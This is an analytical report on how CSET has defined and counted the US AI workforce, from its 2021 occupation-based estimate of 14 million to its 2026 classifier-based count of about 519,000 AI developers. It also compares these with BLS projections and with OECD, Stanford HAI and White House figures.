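# The Size and Growth of the US AI Workforce in CSET's Estimates

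## Who counts as an AI worker in CSET's 2021 definition

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published two very different estimates of the size of the artificial intelligence (AI) workforce in the United States. In *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) counted everyone in occupations that supply people for AI development or could do so, which came to 14 million people, about 9% of everyone employed in 2018. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) counted only people whose own jobs contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, which came to about 519,000.

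CSET was founded in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. That September, *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) set out a policy and research agenda. Congress and the Defense Department wanted to know whether the country had enough AI workers, but little data existed on anyone without a doctorate. CSET tried to fill this gap with a series of three papers in 2021. In January, Gehlhaus and Mutis defined and counted the workforce. The second paper examined employment and wage growth for signs of shortages, and in October *U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues, 2021) recommended education and training policies.

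### The federal data behind the count

Gehlhaus and Mutis built their definition on information that the federal government already collects. It is based mainly on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the government's system of codes for occupations. In this system, a job is the set of activities that one person performs, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. For instance, a staff nurse in a coronary care unit falls under registered nurses, code 29-1141. The 2018 edition lists 867 detailed occupations, and every federal agency that publishes statistics on occupations has to use it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*.

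Gehlhaus and Mutis used O*NET, a U.S. Department of Labor database of the tasks, skills and knowledge that each occupation involves, to learn what people in an occupation do. The department gathers most of this information by surveying workers. Each entry lists between 4 and 40 tasks, about 20 on average.

The head count came from the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly household survey by the Census Bureau. Respondents give their occupation and a very brief description of their main duties, and coders use these answers to assign occupation codes. Coders for household surveys usually cannot ask respondents to clarify their answers, as BLS notes, so these surveys generally sort people into broader groups than employer surveys do.

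### The definition and its four categories

Gehlhaus and Mutis define the AI workforce as a set of occupations. An occupation belongs to it if it includes people who are "qualified to work in AI or on an AI development team", or people whose knowledge, skills and abilities would let them work on an AI product or application "with minor training". CSET found 54 such occupations and calls everyone in them the "AI workforce". "Potential AI talent pool" would be a more accurate name, since membership depends on what people in an occupation could do rather than what they do now. The definition also sets no minimum share of qualified people for an occupation to count, which greatly affects the total.

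The definition is based on a simple model of how organisations develop AI. Someone identifies a need, a team designs and builds a product, testers check it, and then it goes into use and needs maintenance. Gehlhaus and Mutis apply the model to all kinds of AI, from playlist suggestions to autonomous delivery drones, and they stress that the work takes managers, lawyers and buyers as well as programmers. The definition excludes people who only use or operate a finished system. Gehlhaus and Mutis place each AI occupation in one of four categories.

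| Category | What qualifies an occupation | Examples | Number of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | Its members work on AI or could at once do so | Software developers, statisticians, information security analysts | 16 |
| Technical Team 2 | Its members have related technical skills and could do AI work with little or no extra training | Electrical engineers, medical scientists, economists | 16 |
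| Product Team | Its members complement the technical staff in developing a product | Project management specialists, graphic designers, data entry keyers | 15 |
| Commercial Team | Its members help an organisation to scale, market or buy AI | Marketing managers, purchasing managers, sales engineers | 7 |

The Product Team and the Commercial Team make up the support roles and account for 22 of the 54 occupations. Some occupations could fit several categories, depending on the employer, but CSET assigns each to only one.

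Even Technical Team 1 includes people who do not work on AI, such as a database administrator who has never worked on a machine-learning model. Gehlhaus and Mutis's figure of 14 million is an occupation-based count, meaning that it includes everyone in the chosen AI occupations. They counted this way because they wanted the total pool of people AI projects could draw on, and they saw no way to estimate exactly what share of each occupation was already working on AI.

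### How CSET chose the 54 occupations

Gehlhaus and Mutis began their selection with a list of AI-related skills maintained by Burning Glass, a company now called Lightcast that sells data on job postings. Toney and Flagg (2020) had already used the list in *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent* to find AI-related postings. Gehlhaus and Mutis added terms from the literature on AI teams and split phrases into their parts, so that "artificial intelligence" also yielded "artificial" and "intelligence".

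This gave them 41 keywords. They marked 22 as "major" because these were stronger signs of AI, among them "machine learning", "neural net" and "robotic". The other 19, such as "data", "computer" and "test", were "minor" because they have many uses unrelated to AI. The division is not very strict. "Software", "mathematical" and "automate" are major, but "automation" is minor.

Gehlhaus and Mutis then searched for these words in the titles, tasks and work activities of all O*NET occupations, and sorted the matches by SOC code. This kind of keyword matching produces false matches. Toney and Flagg found that every job posting from the restaurant chain Panda Express had been classified as data science because "Pandas" is a data science skill, and they had to remove such errors by hand.

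People made the decisions here too. If an occupation had major keywords, the team looked for reasons to exclude it. If it had only minor ones, the team looked for reasons to include it, and rejected some occupations, such as retail salespersons, at first glance. For each remaining occupation, the team picked out the three to six most relevant tasks and asked whether the occupation fit any role in CSET's model of AI development. If it didn't, the team asked whether its members had related skills that would let them perform one of those roles with minor training. The answer was yes, no or maybe.

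The team used job titles to settle the doubtful cases. The Census Bureau lists more than 33,000 titles with the occupation code for each, and the team read the titles under a code to see what sort of workers it included.

The team then assigned each occupation to one of the four categories by comparing its tasks with the development model and with published descriptions of AI teams. Operations research analysts, for example, went into Technical Team 1 because they formulate mathematical models of problems, which is close to the technical work of designing AI. Graphic designers went into the Product Team because they use software to lay out and prototype products, which suggested that many of them work as user-experience designers. Finally, Gehlhaus and Mutis matched the SOC codes to the Census Bureau's occupation codes so that they could get the number of people in each occupation from the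 ACS.

### Hard cases

CSET includes aircraft mechanics and service technicians in the Product Team. Gehlhaus and Mutis cite tasks such as modifying aircraft structures and fabricating parts with metalworking machines, and they believe that with minor training these workers could build or repair hardware that contains AI. The argument is weak. Only one of the two tasks they quote contains a word from their keyword list, "machine", and there it refers to metalworking equipment. CSET also leaves out the person who operates an AI-guided drone, though the mechanic who repairs it is not obviously closer to AI development.

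The case for including medical and health services managers in the Product Team is stronger. They develop computerised record systems and keep up with data-processing technology, and Gehlhaus and Mutis believe these managers could oversee the development of medical AI applications. Some surely could, but the definition counts all 730,700 people who were in the occupation in 2018. Together with 185,810 aircraft mechanics, they make up about 6.5% of the potential AI talent pool.

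CSET's 2021 definition excludes interpreters and translators. The team considered this a clear case based on the keywords and tasks, as it did with musicians. The definition includes data entry keyers, presumably because AI teams need people to prepare data, but an interpreter could arguably learn to prepare text for a translation system just as quickly.

CSET excluded postsecondary teachers because it wanted only those in a few disciplines, and the Census codes do not separate them from the rest. More detailed federal figures showed that the relevant teachers made up less than a quarter of the occupation. CSET excluded a residual group of managers, as well as sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing, for the same reason. The definition therefore normally leaves out a computer science professor who trains neural networks, even though it includes aircraft mechanics.

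CSET was less cautious with other broad occupation codes. Six of its AI occupations are "All Other" groups, which the SOC uses for workers who fit no separate occupation. The figures in CSET's list add up to about 2.2 million people in these groups, or 16% of the pool. One of the groups included data scientists in 2018, so CSET could hardly have dropped all six. Gehlhaus and Mutis acknowledge that only some of the workers in certain codes may belong to an AI occupation, but they count the whole group.

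### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

CSET's definition depends heavily on the phrase "minor training", which CSET never measures. Gehlhaus and Mutis do not say how many hours or courses it involves, or what it costs. They cite *What You Do at Work Matters*, a 2018 paper by Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer, for the claim that people can move into AI work with relative ease, but they do not test the claim on their own 54 occupations. Gehlhaus and colleagues later interviewed ten companies engaged in AI and found that most offered no internal training or incentives for learning AI skills, and that all stressed a four-year degree as a minimum requirement for AI and AI-related jobs. Ten companies are not a representative sample, but the interviews suggest that people who are able to learn AI work can still struggle to get the chance to do it.

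Inclusion also depends on judgement, which Gehlhaus and Mutis list as a limitation. They do not report how often reviewers disagreed, or how much the total would change if the borderline occupations were classified the other way. Reclassifying a single group as large as the health managers can change the total by hundreds of thousands of workers.

CSET's one numerical check is weak. AI occupations average 95.2 keyword hits, against 19.5 for all other occupations. But CSET had used the same keywords to help select the AI occupations, so a large gap was almost certain. It also counted every hit separately, so one mention of "artificial intelligence" could count three times, once for the phrase and once for each word. A proper test would need evidence from outside the keyword scan, such as career histories showing how often people in these occupations move into AI jobs and what training they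 needed first.

O*NET is a weak source for identifying work that involves a fast-moving technology. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reports that its entries are based on an average of only 71 observations, updates are infrequent, and some of the data go back to 2006. An old task list can easily omit AI work that has since become part of an occupation.

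Gehlhaus and Mutis state that the 14 million measures potential supply, and that not everyone in these occupations works on AI. But the label "AI workforce" can mislead, and people can easily repeat the number without the caveat. Gehlhaus and colleagues open their October paper by saying that the "AI workforce" stood at 14 million in 2019, and explain only later that the figure counts everyone in the included occupations. A reader who stopped at the summary could easily take it for a count of AI developers.

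CSET took a similar view of its old method in April 2026, when it introduced a narrower definition. It said occupation-based counts give a comprehensive picture of potential supply. But it found that they overcount by including whole occupations in which only some people develop AI, and undercount by missing AI development in occupations not on the list.

Defining AI workers by occupation let CSET use federal data. Because the 54 occupations have SOC codes, anyone can look up their members' age, education, pay and location in the ACS, which also covers the self-employed, whom surveys of employers miss. Counts based on LinkedIn profiles can't be linked to federal data this way. The list can also be applied to job-postings data that use the same codes. The committee that revises the SOC tries to keep its series continuous, so CSET could count the same occupations again in later years and see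 how fast they were growing. However, the match between Census and SOC codes is imperfect, especially after the 2018 revision.

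## Fourteen million workers by role, degree and growth

### The pool in 2018

Gehlhaus and Mutis divided the 14 million people in AI occupations in 2018 among the four categories as follows.

| Category | People in 2018 | Share of all employed | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | 4,759,090 | 3.0% | 34% |
| Technical Team 2 | 3,006,580 | 1.9% | 21% |
| Product Team | 4,350,740 | 2.8% | 31% |
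| Commercial Team | 1,908,340 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Total | 14,024,750 | 8.9% | 100% |

The two technical teams make up about 55% of the potential AI talent pool, and support roles make up the other 45%. An estimate of how many people could do technical work on AI therefore starts from 7.8 million rather than 14 million. At most 4.8 million of them could begin immediately.

The ten largest occupations account for 53% of the pool. The top five are software developers (1,350,240 people), management analysts (907,970), computer occupations not classified separately (828,510), medical and health services managers (730,700) and project management specialists (726,120). The pool included only 31,090 computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to what people usually mean by an AI researcher. A 3% rise in the number of software developers would add more people to the pool than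 there are research scientists in it, so the total is of little use for judging the supply of researchers.

The total also depends heavily on the debatable choice to include five occupations in the Product Team: management analysts, medical and health services managers, clinical laboratory technologists and technicians, data entry keyers, and aircraft mechanics. Together they had 2,475,410 workers in 2018. Without them, the total falls by 18% to about 11.5 million, or 7.3% of employed people, and the Product Team loses more than half its members. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since some management analysts surely help plan AI projects.

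CSET left out a residual group of managers, which had about 1.2 million jobs in 2022 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). If CSET had counted this group in full, as it did six other residual groups, its AI workforce total would probably have exceeded 15 million.

The source of the data also matters, especially for single occupations. BLS relies largely on reports from employers, and some of its figures are very different from those in the ACS. For example, the ACS found 288,320 people in the residual group of physical scientists in 2018, while BLS counted only 25,400 jobs there in 2022. For the residual group of business operations specialists, the ACS figure was 348,270 and the BLS figure 1,174,800. Survey coders and employers probably place the same people in different groups, since four years of hiring and firing can hardly explain such gaps. The category totals are therefore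 much less certain than they look, and the Commercial Team would have been over 40% larger with the BLS figure for business operations specialists.

### Workers' degrees

Most workers in all four categories had at least a bachelor's degree in 2018, compared with about a third of all employed Americans.

| Category | Bachelor's degree or higher | Doctorate | Most common fields of bachelor's degree |
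|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | 72.3% | 2.3% | Computer science (28.0%), engineering (19.6%) |
| Technical Team 2 | 76.2% | 9.5% | Engineering (44.6%), biology (9.4%) |
| Product Team | 56.2% | 1.8% | Business (20.5%), engineering (9.9%) |
| Commercial Team | 65.6% | 1.1% | Business (35.3%), communications (10.8%) |
| All employed | 35.2% | 1.5% | |

About 3.6% of the pool, or roughly 500,000 people, had a doctorate. More than half of them were in Technical Team 2, which includes physicists, biologists and medical scientists. Most of these people had doctorates in subjects other than AI, so the half million is not a count of AI researchers. Technical Team 1 had only about 110,000 people with doctorates. About a third of the pool, or 4.6 million people, had no bachelor's degree.

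These figures describe the people who hold the jobs, so they don't show whether AI work requires a degree. Gehlhaus and Mutis give two other possible reasons for the high share of graduates. Young people fill many of the new jobs in fast-growing technical occupations, and they are more likely than earlier generations to have attended a four-year college, whatever job they end up in. Gehlhaus and Mutis also cite research that found about 40% of recent graduates were in jobs that didn't require a degree.

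Pay provides some further evidence. In Technical Team 1, workers without a bachelor's degree earned $69,900 on average in 2018, slightly more than the $66,930 that workers with a bachelor's degree earned across the whole economy. Employers clearly valued what these workers could do. However, Technical Team 1 workers whose highest degree was a bachelor's earned $96,570, and the averages don't show whether the two groups did the same jobs.

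Employers' own requirements are a more direct source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists a bachelor's degree as the typical entry-level education for software developers and a master's degree for computer and information research scientists. The ten companies that CSET interviewed in 2021 also treated a four-year degree as a minimum. But employers may ask for a degree just because it makes applicants easier to sort. To find out whether the work itself requires one, researchers would have to compare how well graduates and non-graduates do the same job, and the ACS has no data on performance.

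Graduates have since become more common in the support roles. CSET repeated the analysis with newer ACS data and found that by 2022, over 68% of the Commercial Team and 58% of the Product Team had at least a bachelor's degree.

### Growth from 2015 to 2022

Employment in AI occupations rose by 21% between 2015 and 2019, while total US employment rose by 6%, according to Gehlhaus and colleagues. That is about 4.9% and 1.5% a year. The AI workforce had about 14 million people in 2019, so it grew by about 2.4 million over those four years, roughly a quarter of all US employment growth. Technical occupations grew fastest, according to the second paper in CSET's 2021 series.

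The 21% is less reliable because the Census Bureau introduced new occupation codes into the ACS in 2018. Comparing 2015 with 2019 requires translating the old codes into the new ones, and they don't match perfectly.

Project management specialists, for example, became a separate occupation only with the 2018 revision. Before that, most belonged to catch-all groups of business and computer occupations. CSET counts both groups as AI occupations, so this change mainly moves people between categories and has little effect on the total. Other changes may have added people to the pool or removed them. The comparison between 2018 and 2022 avoids this problem because the ACS used the new codes in both years.

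CSET puts the AI workforce at 14 million in both 2018 and 2019, even though it was growing by almost 5% a year. Rounding could hide growth of less than 3.4%, because the exact figure for 2018 was 14.02 million and anything below 14.5 million rounds to 14 million. But growth of 4.9% would have brought the workforce to 14.7 million, which rounds to 15 million. Either the workforce grew more slowly that year, or CSET matched the codes somewhat differently in its later papers.

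By 2022, 10.4% of all workers were in AI occupations, according to CSET. The Commercial Team had grown by 27% since 2018 and the Product Team by 15%, with the two technical teams in between. Applying these growth rates to the 2018 figures gives an AI workforce of 16.4 to 17.3 million people.

The 10.4% share gives a similar result. Total US jobs rose by only 2.2% between 2018 and 2022, from 160.9 to 164.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the number of employed people in the ACS grew at the same rate, 10.4% of them would be about 16.7 million people in 2022. The pool would then have grown by roughly a fifth in four years, even though the country lost 9 million jobs in 2020.

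The size of the pool and the amount of AI work can change separately. If a software developer leaves a bank to join an AI company, the amount of AI work goes up but the pool stays the same size. If a hospital creates a new job for an administrator, the pool grows but the amount of AI work may not change. The ACS has no question about whether people work on AI, so its data can't show how much of the pool's growth is growth in AI work.

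CSET overlooks this distinction in analyzing the 2022 data. It notes that Technical Team 1 and the Product Team make up over half of the pool, and concludes that most of the AI workforce is either working on AI or supporting the development of AI products. This doesn't follow, because both categories include everyone who could do such work. CSET also takes the Commercial Team's 27% growth as a sign that jobs in scaling, marketing and buying AI are becoming more important. But this category consists of workers such as marketing managers, logisticians and purchasing agents, most of whom may have nothing to do with AI. It would also have grown if retailers had hired more logisticians to handle online orders during the pandemic.

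### Old and new projections

In October 2021, Gehlhaus and colleagues wrote that employment in AI occupations would grow twice as fast as total employment over the next decade. CSET's Dewey Murdick later gave the period as 2019 to 2029 and named BLS's occupational projections among the data used. BLS estimates how many jobs each occupation will have in ten years, and adding up its estimates for the 54 AI occupations gives a projection for the whole group.

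In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment is projected to grow by only 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, after growing by 10.9% in the previous decade. Growth twice as fast as that would be only 7% in ten years. Between 2015 and 2019, the AI workforce grew by more than 7% every two years on average.

The projection for 2019 to 2029 also appears to have been too low, at least for the first few years. Between 2018 and 2022, the pool grew about eight to ten times as fast as the total number of jobs. The ratio is so high partly because the pandemic held back total employment.

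Later BLS projections showed faster growth in technical occupations. In the 2022 to 2032 projections, the 16 occupations in Technical Team 1 grow 17%, from 4.75 million jobs to 5.55 million, compared with 2.8% for all occupations. The newest projections show slower growth for several of these occupations, especially software developers. The table compares these two sets of projections for some large AI occupations and a few smaller ones closely related to AI.

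| Occupation | Projected change, 2022–2032 | Projected change, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +25.7% | +10.2% |
| Medical and health services managers | +28.4% | +24.2% |
| Computer systems analysts | +9.6% | +7.9% |
| Computer occupations, all other | +9.7% | +5.1% |
| Industrial engineers | +11.7% | +12.4% |
| Data scientists | +35.2% | +34.6% |
| Computer programmers | −11.2% | −7.3% |
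| Computer and information research scientists | +22.7% | +21.8% |
| All occupations | +2.8% | +3.5% |

Most of the newer growth rates come directly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Those for systems analysts, programmers and the catch-all category of other computer occupations come from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes BLS data. BLS projects 5.5% growth for business and financial occupations, which include management analysts and project management specialists, two of the five largest AI occupations. It projects 7.3% growth for computer and mathematical occupations, about twice the rate for all occupations.

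The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lowered its outlook for software developers with each of these projections. Its projection for 2024 to 2034, which falls between the two in the table, was for growth of 15.8%. BLS once expected the country to have 2.0 million developers by 2032 and now expects fewer than 1.9 million by 2035. It still predicts strong demand, partly because companies need developers to build software for AI, robotics and connected devices.

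For other occupations, BLS's projections were much too low. There were 168,900 data scientists in 2022, and BLS expected 228,200 by 2032. By 2025 there were already 275,600, although some may be analysts whose employers changed their job titles. There were 640,400 medical and health services managers in 2025, almost as many as BLS had expected for 2032.

Further errors are likely because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections that technology will keep changing at its past pace. The bureau acknowledges that its methods are not designed to capture extremely rapid change. This weakness is especially serious in the projections for programmers and software developers, since AI can now write a lot of their code.

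Even if the newest projections are accurate, much of the growth will have little to do with AI. BLS expects the country to gain 174,700 software developers and 155,100 medical and health services managers by 2035. It attributes the strong growth in health care employment to an ageing population and to chronic diseases such as diabetes and cancer.

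## The 2026 count of AI developers and other estimates

In April 2026 CSET introduced a narrower definition of the AI workforce that covers only people who help build AI systems. The ACS can't identify these people, so the count that followed two months later used job postings and online worker profiles.

### Why CSET narrowed its definition

CSET argued that the label "AI workforce" often mixes three labour markets: people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI is changing. An engineer who trains language models builds AI, a marketing manager who drafts adverts with a chatbot uses it, and a translator may lose work to it without using it. More university places in machine learning could increase the number of engineers but would do little for the translator. The groups overlap, since many people who build AI also write code with AI tools, but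 estimating how much AI a country can develop requires a count of the builders.

CSET's 2021 figure was an occupation-based count. Most recent research, including work by Stanford, the Brookings Institution and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses skills-based counts instead. Researchers take a list of AI skills, usually Lightcast's, and count every job posting or worker profile that mentions at least one of them. This method picks up new tools as soon as employers ask for them, and it can find AI jobs in any occupation. However, CSET believes it overstates AI development, because a single mention is enough even if AI is only a small part of the job. The counts can also jump when employers start adding a fashionable term to their adverts.

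### Which jobs count

CSET now counts roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita take this to mean designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying models, and building AI applications and the software that supports them. Their experts answered two questions about each job with yes, maybe or no.

| Does the role directly contribute to AI development? | It requires technical AI skills | It may require them | It doesn't require them |
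|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Maybe | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| No | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Workers who clearly contribute to AI development always count as AI developers, and their AI skills matter only when the contribution is uncertain. In CSET's examples, a project manager on a technical AI development team counts, but a cloud database administrator doesn't, because the administrator provides general infrastructure and needs no AI-specific skills.

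These rules are looser than CSET's written definition. In April, CSET wrote that a position counts only if it requires AI-related expertise, and the June definition also requires specialised knowledge. Under the decision matrix, though, a role with no such requirement still counts if it contributes directly, which is probably how some project managers qualify. The new count therefore still includes some support roles, but only those that are part of AI development.

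### How CSET found the jobs

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita started with 56,000 US job postings from Lightcast. They drew some at random from all postings and the rest from those that mentioned AI or machine learning, so the set would contain enough AI jobs. Experts labelled 1,023 of the postings by hand and judged 230 to be AI development jobs. They looked mainly at job titles and duties, because a list of required skills doesn't show whether a worker will build AI or just use it.

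The team then wrote more than 60 labelling rules. Some searched for words, treating the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" as evidence of an AI development job and the title "attorney" as evidence against. Others used a language model to assess the duties. For example, a business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product counts as an AI developer, but one who builds dashboards and has only conceptual knowledge of machine learning doesn't. The rules sometimes gave conflicting results, so the team used a program called Snorkel to combine them into one provisional label for each posting.

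The team labelled 50,000 postings this way and used them to train a logistic regression model, a fairly simple statistical classifier, to label any posting yes or no. This was much cheaper than having experts read 50,000 postings, but the classifier could learn any mistakes in the rules.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita ran the classifier on all 484.6 million US postings that Lightcast had collected from January 2010 to February 2026. It identified 1.6 million AI development jobs, or 0.3% of the total. About a fifth of these (331,445) were from 2025, when they made up 0.8% of all postings. Their share fell in 2023, when demand for technical workers in general dropped, but has risen since 2024.

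Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers account for nearly 45% of the 1.6 million postings. But even occupations closely tied to AI include a lot of other work. The classifier accepted 94% of postings for machine learning engineers, 74% for natural language processing engineers, 66% for general AI engineers and only 52% for data scientists. It rejected a posting for a machine learning engineer to build mapping software with sensor data, and one for a generative AI engineer to teach clients about AI development. An occupation-based count would include all of these jobs.

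### How accurate the classifier is

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita tested the classifier on another 108 postings that they had labelled by hand. They write that 45 of these were AI development jobs, but their results table gives 63, apparently because it swaps the two groups. Only 45 fits the percentages they report. The classifier must have found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63 postings.

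The classifier was therefore right about 99 of the 108 postings, or 91.7%. CSET called this figure accuracy in April but an F1 score in the June paper. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted postings that really are AI development jobs (86.0%), with recall, the share of AI development jobs that the classifier finds (95.6%). The F1 score for AI development jobs is 90.5%. The label matters little here, because the average of the F1 scores for AI development jobs and other jobs, weighted by the size of each group, is also 91.7%.

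A bigger problem is that AI development jobs made up 42% of the test but only about 0.3% of all postings, so the 86% precision doesn't carry over to the full data. In the test, the classifier wrongly labelled 11% of the other jobs as AI development. At that rate it would have given that label to more than 50 million postings in the full data, but it did so for only 1.6 million. Its error rate on ordinary postings must therefore be far lower, presumably because adverts for nurses and lorry drivers are easy to reject.

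But if the classifier wrongly accepted just 0.1% of the roughly 483 million other job postings, it would produce about 483,000 false hits, or 30% of the 1.6 million. A test with 63 such postings is far too small to measure an error rate of one in a thousand. CSET could estimate the share of false hits much better by having experts check a few hundred postings drawn at random from the 1.6 million.

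### From job postings to workers

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita used the postings to estimate how many people already work in AI development. For each occupation, they calculated:

AI development workers = (AI development postings ÷ all postings) × people employed

If 100,000 people worked as data scientists, for instance, a 52% share of postings would mean 52,000 AI development workers. The results for all occupations added up to about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of employed Americans.

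The number of people in each occupation comes from Lightcast's worker profiles, which it collects mainly from online sources, so people with no online presence are missing. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita expect this to matter less in such a technical field, which seems reasonable. CSET uses the same method for PATHWISE, its online map of technology workers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for that tool defines employment as a number of worker profiles.

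The formula also assumes that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's existing jobs as of its job postings. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The OECD economists Green and Lamby (2023) made a similar assumption in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*. They cite research showing that the education employers ask for in Lightcast's US postings matches the education of people in the same occupations. This gives the assumption some support, but workers' education changes much more slowly than the demand for AI skills.

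The assumption could be wrong in either direction. In a growing field, new jobs are more likely to involve AI than jobs filled ten years ago, so postings would overstate the number of AI developers. The same would happen if AI developers changed jobs more often than their colleagues, because employers would advertise their positions more often. But a company can also move its own software developers to an AI project without advertising anything. Some employers also post jobs they don't intend to fill. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" and cautions that they aren't the same as vacancies.

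Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also don't specify which years' postings go into the formula, and they should, because the choice could more than double the total. AI development's share of postings was about 2.4 times as high in 2025 as over the whole period since 2010. If they used the whole period, and each occupation's share has risen in the same proportion, the 2025 shares would give about 1.25 million workers instead of 519,000. They may well have used recent postings, since PATHWISE uses workforce data from January 2025 onwards.

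Managers such as vice presidents of engineering make up a larger share of the estimated workforce than of the job postings. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita plan to study whether this reflects a gap between the workers employers have and those they want. The difference may simply arise because companies fill many senior positions by promotion, without advertising them.

### Why the old definition now gives 28 million

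Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also applied CSET's 2021 definition, from Gehlhaus and Mutis, to the Lightcast data. The definition covered 80 million of the job postings since 2010 and nearly 28 million current workers, about a sixth of all employed Americans. In the 2022 ACS, the same definition covered only 10.4% of workers, or roughly 17 million people.

Growth can explain only part of this difference. The potential AI talent pool grew by about a fifth between 2018 and 2022, and at the same pace it would have reached about 20 million by 2026. The other 8 million must come mostly from the data or from how CSET matched occupations to it.

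Professionals are more likely than other workers to have online profiles, but this can't explain the extra people by itself. Even if everyone in an AI occupation had a profile, the count would be too high only if some profiles were duplicates, out of date or assigned to the wrong occupation. All three seem likely. People who retire or lose their jobs often leave their profiles unchanged, and someone who uses the title "consultant" could be counted as a management analyst. In the ACS, people also describe their main duties, which gives coders more information for choosing an occupation.

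The new estimate of 519,000 comes from the same profiles, so it may also be too high. If the profiles overstate employment in the relevant occupations by 40%, as the gap between 28 million and 20 million would suggest, the number of AI development workers would be about 370,000. The error could be smaller for machine learning engineers than for management analysts, but CSET hasn't published a comparison with federal data for each occupation.

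The change of definition also makes a larger difference than CSET's two headline figures suggest. The 14 million of 2018 is 27 times the 519,000 of 2026, but on the same Lightcast data the old definition gives 54 times as many people as the new one. PATHWISE used an occupation-based count until June 2026, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* explains, and then switched to the classifier. Its users could easily mistake this change for a collapse in employment.

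### Other counts of AI workers

Green and Lamby count workers with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems, even if they don't do so in their current jobs. Like CSET, they multiply the AI share of each occupation's postings by the number of people employed in it. But they count a posting as AI if it asks for at least one skill from a list, and they take employment from household surveys rather than online profiles. The think tank ITIF reports their result for the United States as 0.37% of workers in 2019 (*US Ranks 10th Among OECD Countries in Share of Employees*, 2023). That put the country 10th of 24, just above the average of 0.34%. With about 158 million people employed, that share equals roughly 580,000 Americans.

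Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a more recent skills-based count, but it counts job postings rather than people. In 2025, 2.56% of US postings listed AI skills. California had 170,881 of these postings, or 17.18%, which implies a national total of about 995,000. CSET found only a third as many AI development jobs in the same company's data for the same year.

The definition accounts for most of this gap. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, a posting counts if it lists at least one AI-related skill, including skills in areas such as AI ethics and governance. Lightcast updates the list of skills every year. In 2025, US employers asked for ChatGPT in over 14,000 postings and for prompt engineering (writing good instructions for AI models) in over 22,000. Many of these jobs probably involve using AI rather than building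 it.

Stanford HAI also publishes figures from LinkedIn, which classifies about 0.6% of its female American members and 1.1% of the men as AI talent. These shares are higher than CSET's 0.3%, but LinkedIn members aren't typical of all workers, so applying the percentages to the whole workforce would overstate the total.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in its *AI Talent Report* of January 2025, counted degrees instead of workers because it wanted to include people with relevant training who worked elsewhere, such as a machine learning graduate in finance. It judged 154 of 2,320 academic fields relevant to AI software or hardware. Some of these, such as solar energy technology and occupational safety and health technology, are as debatable as CSET's aircraft mechanics. A narrow definition would have left very few people, since US universities awarded only 205 doctorates in artificial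 intelligence in 2022, compared with 1,484 in computer science. These are yearly numbers of graduates, so they can't be compared directly with a count of everyone in the workforce. They also leave out people who learned AI without a degree, and the Council notes that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school.

| Source | Group counted | Data | Year | US result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehlhaus and Mutis | Everyone in the 54 AI occupations | ACS | 2018 | 14.0 million people, 8.9% of workers |
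| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, old definition | Everyone in AI occupations | Lightcast profiles | 2026 | Nearly 28 million people |
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, new definition | AI development workers | Lightcast postings and profiles | 2026 | 519,000 people, 0.3% of workers |
| Green and Lamby | Workers with AI skills | Lightcast postings and a household survey | 2019 | About 580,000 people, 0.37% of workers |
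| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | AI development postings | Lightcast postings | 2025 | 331,445 postings, 0.8% of all postings |
| Stanford HAI | Postings with at least one AI skill | Lightcast postings | 2025 | About 995,000 postings, 2.56% of all postings |
| Stanford HAI | AI talent on LinkedIn | LinkedIn profiles | 2025 | 0.6% of female and 1.1% of male members |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Degrees in AI-relevant fields | Federal data on degrees | 2022 | No count of workers; 205 doctorates in AI itself |

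### Did the number of AI workers fall after 2019?

The OECD share implies about 60,000 more AI workers in 2019 than CSET found in 2026. The number is very unlikely to have fallen, because AI development's share of job postings has grown since 2010 and was still growing in 2025. Green and Lamby also found that the average share of workers with AI skills across the OECD rose from 0.07% in 2011 to 0.34% in 2019, mainly because employers asked for AI skills in a growing share of postings within each occupation. They measured that share of postings in the US and applied it to every country, so the increase is mostly evidence about American employers.

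The main reason for the higher OECD figure is probably that Green and Lamby include anyone with AI skills who could build AI systems, whereas CSET looks for people who do build them. Green and Lamby call their estimates a likely upper bound, mostly because they applied US shares to countries where demand for AI skills was probably lower. That doesn't affect the American figure, but they also expect some overestimation from using job postings, since growing companies advertise more jobs and highly skilled jobs are more likely to appear online.

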